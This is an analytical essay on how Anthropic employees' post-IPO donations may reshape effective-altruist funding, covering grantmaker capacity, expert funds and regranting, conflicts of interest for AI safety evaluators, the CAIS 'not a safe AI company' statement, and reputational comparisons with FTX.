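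Coefficient's experience suggests that a shortage of staff has limited spending more than a shortage of good projects has. Its technical AI safety team tripled over about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team believed that its grants still did about as much good per dollar. If it had already been funding everything worthwhile, the extra $100 million should have gone to noticeably worse projects. But the team was judging its own grants, and most were too recent to have shown results.

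Spending has since grown even faster. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it sped up by requiring active approval for a typical grant from only one person besides the investigator. Staff approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. More grantmakers can now make decisions, but fewer colleagues check each one. Coefficient still named staff time as the main limit on its growth.

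Coefficient told applicants in its hiring appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The writer Scott Alexander doubted that grantmakers had to be so scarce. He had served as a temporary grantmaker for SFF, which asks people who know the field to spend a month or two investigating and then moves millions of dollars on their advice. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this approach works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million.

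A Coefficient manager replied that a good organisation may lack money because it is looking for other funders, because its extra projects fall below Coefficient's bar, or because Coefficient has not had time to look at it again. New staff would also spend much of their time working out which organisations ought to exist and recruiting founders for them, which takes far longer than judging applications. This explains well why Coefficient wants experienced people. But Alexander's point still holds when a proven organisation is only waiting for Coefficient to find time. In that case, a part-time adviser or an Anthropic employee who knows the organisation's work could help.

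### Expert funds or individual judgement

Anthropic's employees can choose charities themselves or leave the choice to an expert fund. One argument for funds is that they save employees time. Hundreds of charities might deserve their money, and each gains by approaching donors directly. But if they all do, every charity has to hire fundraisers, and employees who already work 60 to 80 hours a week have to assess unsolicited pitches. Employees may also start to wonder whether new friends will ask them for money. One adviser who has spoken to Anthropic staff says most would rather pick a fund manager they trust.

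Critics accept that this is efficient but worry that if most gifts passed through the funds, a few dozen people would control much of EA's money and there would be less experimentation. There are few funds, they hold similar views, and those working on AI coordinate closely. Some of these critics remember FTX's regranting fondly because it let people outside the main funders back unusual projects.

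Their disagreement is partly about whether the usual projects still need money. One critic thinks most of the benefit from farm animal welfare work comes from the first $20 million to $40 million a year, so a conventional fund would waste much of any money beyond that. A funder in the field replied that the whole movement has only about $250 million a year and can still help several animals with each extra dollar. If the funder is right, a conventional fund is a good choice even for a very large gift, but the critic's view implies that donors need people who will look beyond the usual projects.

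The main objection to regranting is waste. One person who had nearly received an FTX regrant guessed that the programme had wasted a lot of money, though they wanted to see more similar experiments. The critic agreed about the waste but thought the best grants would make up for it. Neither had figures to settle this. Regranting also takes work that Anthropic's employees may not want to do. FTX paid staff to choose the regrantors and screen their recommendations.

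Regranting is also hard to scale. Manifund, a platform that still uses regrantors, made 234 grants in 2025 with about $6 million, or roughly $26,000 each. Coefficient made 226 AI safety grants with about $400 million. To give away $1 billion, Manifund would need about 39,000 grants of its usual size. It suits people starting something new, whom a large funder can easily miss, but it could not give away most of the Anthropic money without making much larger grants.

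A compromise is to create more large funders that disagree with each other. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues for this and notes that Coefficient is the main or only funder in some areas. One reader discussing *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) wanted something similar in global health, with money for other charity evaluators such as the Happier Lives Institute, which uses a different measure of wellbeing.

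Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has said there is "a great deal of room for other organizations" and that he does not expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant. But Smith reported that Coefficient was likely to be one of the two main channels for the new AI money, alongside the OpenAI Foundation.

Employees can already choose other advisers, including Longview and the Astralis Foundation, but these offer a second opinion only if their staff think differently. The people who run AI safety grantmaking teams mostly gained their experience inside EA, and one of Coefficient's grantmakers left in 2026 to work on strategy at Astralis. When Coefficient's manager gave examples of successful recruits hired almost straight from university, another reader pointed out that all had attended Harvard or Oxford.

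## How the money may influence those who receive it

Anthropic's employees already know many of the people who test and criticise their company, and often agree with them about AI. Those people may test the company less strictly and criticise it less if employees' gifts start to pay their salaries. Commentators also worry that so much money will attract people who only pretend to care about doing good, and that effective altruism will share the blame if Anthropic does something terrible.

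### Whether critics can depend on Anthropic's shareholders

A donor can influence a field without giving anyone instructions. In March 2026, one effective altruist described how this can happen. EA made AI safety a priority, so people in the movement took jobs at AI companies. Some of those companies became very valuable, and their employees now plan to give part of their wealth to EA organisations, including some that evaluate the companies. The writer called this a "Moloch", Scott Alexander's name for a trap that many people build together without anyone choosing it. The writer admitted that the name fits only loosely, because Alexander's traps come from competition.

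If employees give mostly to groups that test AI models, and very little to groups that campaign for a halt, the testers can hire more people and publish more. After a few years they look like the mainstream of the field, even though nobody has threatened the campaigners and no researcher has changed a finding.

Advisers could add to the effect, though so far this is conjecture. If an Anthropic employee gives $1 million to a fund for testing AI models, the fund can move $1 million of its other money from testing to a campaign for a pause. An employee who opposes the campaign may feel they have paid for it indirectly. A fund that wants to keep such donors has a reason to avoid the campaign, even when its other clients would support it.

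Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient does have personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded it as Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But Coefficient may simply doubt that PauseAI's campaigns work, and outsiders can't tell the reason from the refusal alone.

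It is also hard to say when paying for work you believe in becomes a problem. Under the March argument, it becomes one once a group can no longer afford to publish a finding that would hurt its donors, even if it has no such finding. A drug company that pays the institute testing its drugs has this problem even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest. The problem would be hard to notice in AI safety because nobody can count the catastrophes a safety group prevented, the way researchers can count malaria deaths. Funders therefore rely on expert opinion, and many of the experts work at AI companies or at the groups they fund.

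Anthropic's staff don't all think alike, though, and a critical group needs only a few of them as donors. If 1% of the roughly 2,650 participants each gave 5% of an average $9 million pledge to a campaign for a pause, it would receive about $12 million, but that is only about 0.05% of the stock that employees have pledged. Critics could have more money than before but still make up a smaller part of the field.

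The writer offered predictions that could partly settle whether the worry is right. If it is, within five years Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that call for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest. The worry was wrong if more than half of the money comes from outside the industry and the groups' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic. Growing government budgets and older foundations such as Hewlett and MacArthur make that outcome possible. Slow growth among the groups that call for limits would be weak evidence by itself, since donors might just think those groups are unlikely to succeed.

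#### Who refuses the money

Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the dangers of its models. The new version recommends that outside bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic review AI companies' safety claims. Karnofsky, who led the revision, has noted that employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A nonprofit that owned no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on their value for its income.

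In March 2026, Transformer compared how several organisations handle gifts from the industry.

| Organisation | Work | Policy on industry money |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests AI models for dangerous abilities | Refuses AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Publishes Transformer and supports reporters | Refuses companies that build the most advanced AI, and their employees |
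| Epoch AI | Tracks progress in AI | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Research and advocacy on AI risk | No published policy on gifts from these companies' employees |

METR's written rule would let most Anthropic employees donate, since few of them are executives or work with METR. METR told Transformer that it is usually much stricter in practice and has turned donations down. Employees' donations through pooled funds are harder to screen, because an evaluator may never know whose money it received from the fund. Some effective altruists want every organisation to publish how much of its income comes from people who work at leading AI companies or hold much of their wealth in AI shares. Donor-advised funds make that difficult, because they let donors stay anonymous.

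A group can also protect itself by having many funders. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its main supporters. An organisation that gets a tenth of its budget from Anthropic's staff can risk displeasing them, because it could keep operating without their donations.

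Refusing the money helps a group's judgement more than its image. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (Foundation for Freedom Online, 2026), a hostile account of the field, calls METR "Anthropic's favored" evaluator despite METR's rules. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, makes a similar charge against organisations that warn about AI.

Some critics go further and call concern about AI risk a corporate invention. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers them with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or higher. The survey is good evidence that people outside the companies share the worry, but it doesn't show whether a group that relies on donations from Anthropic's staff would publish a damaging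 report about Anthropic.

#### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) led a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which might suggest that the field can still criticise Anthropic. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CAIS accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as an advantage. CAIS also said the company had dropped its commitments to pause on its own and had lobbied to weaken safety bills. Signatories of the statement, titled *The MisAnthropic Statement*, include MIRI president Nate Soares and Future of Life Institute chair Max Tegmark. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories by November 24.

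But CAIS had already lost the support of EA's main funder. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended an "exit grant" of about $1.9 million, enough to run CAIS for roughly a year. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS) — Total Funding Raised*, a machine-compiled record, lists about $10.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023 and about $3.8 million from SFF in 2024 and 2025. SFF's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, so CAIS was willing to attack a company that one of its backers had invested in.

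These figures end before most of Anthropic's staff could give on a large scale. Other signatories also have independent sources of money. Many are professors, and the Future of Life Institute once received $665 million from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. The statement is good evidence that critics with other sources of money will speak out, but weak evidence that groups would do so if they came to depend on employees' gifts.

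#### How the earlier donors compare

Neither Facebook nor FTX created such a direct conflict, because few EA organisations investigated social networks or cryptocurrency exchanges. FTX did own part of Anthropic while the Future Fund was paying for AI safety work, but that stake was a small part of Bankman-Fried's fortune.

Moskovitz and Tuna had a more serious conflict. They were the largest funders of AI safety nonprofits while holding a stake in Anthropic that would now be worth billions of dollars, and Moskovitz was a nonvoting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report in which their spokesman declines to name the nonprofit that took over the stake in early 2025. Moskovitz told the newspaper that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should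 slow down.

Giving up the stake makes Elmore's accusation less convincing, but the nonprofit still gains when Anthropic's shares rise. As long as the nonprofit's name stays secret, outsiders cannot check whether it funds groups that examine Anthropic.

Giving away shares only partly reduces an employee's conflict of interest. Even someone who pledges as much as the company will match can keep at least half of their equity grant. Most of these donors also still work at Anthropic, so a finding that slowed the company down could affect their jobs as well as their savings.

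### Whether easy money lowers standards

In April 2022, two months after the Future Fund was announced, one effective altruist warned that "the vultures" were circling. People were boasting online that they had won grants by pretending to care, and the writer had heard of chat groups for gaming applications. If sounding like an effective altruist is enough to win $10,000, more people will learn to do it, and funders will find it harder to recognise sincere applicants.

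Another member argued in December 2025 that FTX's collapse had interrupted this discussion before anyone worked out how a community built on trust should handle sudden wealth. In this member's view, the problem never fully went away. Even in 2024, a critic within the movement complained about spending that seemed to be more about travel, adventure and meeting famous people than helping anyone.

By May 2026, the worry was about Anthropic. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, a writer leaving a job to start a charity describes feeling uneasy for the first time since FTX. The writer had received job offers with far more pay than they needed and no clear benefit to the world, and felt daily pressure to move to San Francisco. Some acquaintances were spending more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good.

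These accounts are all testimony, some of it second-hand, and none measures how many grants went to opportunists. People who feel uneasy are also more likely to write about it than people who don't. The 2026 writer thought the new money would probably do good, and wondered whether they had simply stopped fitting in. They felt their earlier unease had been proved right, but the fraud at FTX would have ruined the Future Fund even if every grant had been excellent.

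Several commenters found the evidence thin. One knew of few people whom AI money had corrupted, and thought the people usually cited had wanted profit from the start or had always held unusual views. Another replied that intelligent people who had been corrupted would also have reasonable-sounding explanations, so ruling out anyone who had one would miss most real cases. That is true, but it makes the claim of corruption very hard to disprove. A third pointed out that the Future Fund paid only for long-term projects, while charities working on poverty and animal welfare still needed money. The writer agreed that they had "painted with too broad a brush".

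Higher salaries are also poor evidence of lower standards. AI safety nonprofits compete for staff with companies like Anthropic, and a good researcher may be worth a high salary. One commenter suggested treating extravagance as a drawback that a project can sometimes justify, and not judging AI safety work by how much money it moves.

Anthropic's giving is spread across many employees, which could make opportunists harder to stop. Suppose a dishonest applicant has a 5% chance of fooling any one donor. If the applicant approaches 50 donors who judge separately, the chance that at least one says yes is about 92%. Having many independent donors helps good and bad projects alike find support. Each mistake should cost less than one by a fund as large as FTX's, but employees have less time than professional grantmakers to check references or ask what happened to the last grant.

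### Whether EA will share Anthropic's reputation

FTX damaged the reputation of people who had nothing to do with the fraud. Leading effective altruists had publicly praised Bankman-Fried. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, recounts that Will MacAskill encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn money for charity after they met in 2012, and that Bankman-Fried later worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres, a philosopher and longtime critic who calls EA a cult, also attacks Effective Ventures' $18.5 million purchase of a large country house in Oxfordshire. Critics like Torres see both the fraud and the spending as the conduct of people who thought themselves morally better than everyone else.

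Effective altruism (EA) is still associated with FTX. *The Altruists*, a Netflix drama about Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, came out on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The regranting platform Manifund recently drew angry objections when it hired Ellison, who was convicted for her part in the FTX fraud. Yet Pollard reports that EA's ideas are recovering in the technology circles that now have money to give.

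Facebook's scandals seem to have done Open Philanthropy far less harm. When the public learned in 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, Moskovitz had been gone from the company for ten years. He had not built it in EA's name, and the movement had not encouraged him to start it, so critics of Facebook had little reason to mention his grantees.

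Anthropic looks more like FTX in this respect, though nobody has shown that its wealth comes from fraud. Its donors still work there, and the company presents its business as a way to make AI safer. *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) cites a former employee who remembered an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. The Amodeis' efforts to distance themselves from EA may not help much if one of the company's models causes a disaster. Critics are already making their case, so charities that accept the money could not say later that they had no warning.

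#### Critics and supporters after the listing

Stock, a philosopher, expects some of Anthropic's newly rich employees to persuade themselves that luxury serves the common good. She points to the argument that a donor who lives well can attract other rich people to the cause. Her warning is fair for the wealth employees keep, but it applies less to shares already in a donor-advised fund, which they can't spend on themselves.

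Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, argues that promising to give away billions does not excuse making them recklessly. She notes that Anthropic used more than 90 pages of its listing documents to warn investors about risks, including danger to humanity. Scharpf, an economist who founded a social enterprise in Rwanda, also objects that EA takes credit for methods that development economists invented. She may be right about the credit, but that doesn't change how well bed nets protect children. Her point about risk is more serious, because donating to a malaria charity would not make Anthropic's models safer.

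Jacob Davis objects that the movement mostly pays its own members. According to his figures in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), nearly $490 million of the roughly $840 million that Coefficient granted in 2025 went to long-term risks, chiefly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. Much of the AI money pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships. Any specialised field pays specialists, so this alone is weak evidence of a problem, but it matters more when the people judging the work belong to the same small circle as those doing it.

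Davis also argues that AI safety can hardly be short of money when Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion. This confuses commercial spending with philanthropic spending on safety. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its listing to build and sell AI, and that money does not pay for independent scrutiny of the company. The main philanthropic funders of AI safety expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026.

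The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing helped inspire EA, is more hopeful. He told Pollard that the new wealth was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. The worry about independence barely applies to a charity that sends cash to poor households, because it doesn't write reports about Anthropic.

Leif Wenar of Stanford, who has criticised EA harshly, trusts Anthropic's employees to keep most of their promises. He told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" if they used the money to improve their own industry, because they understand it better than they understand poverty. But AI is also the field where their grantees' conclusions could cost the employees the most. Wenar doubts they can resist commercial pressure unless the whole industry is held to account.
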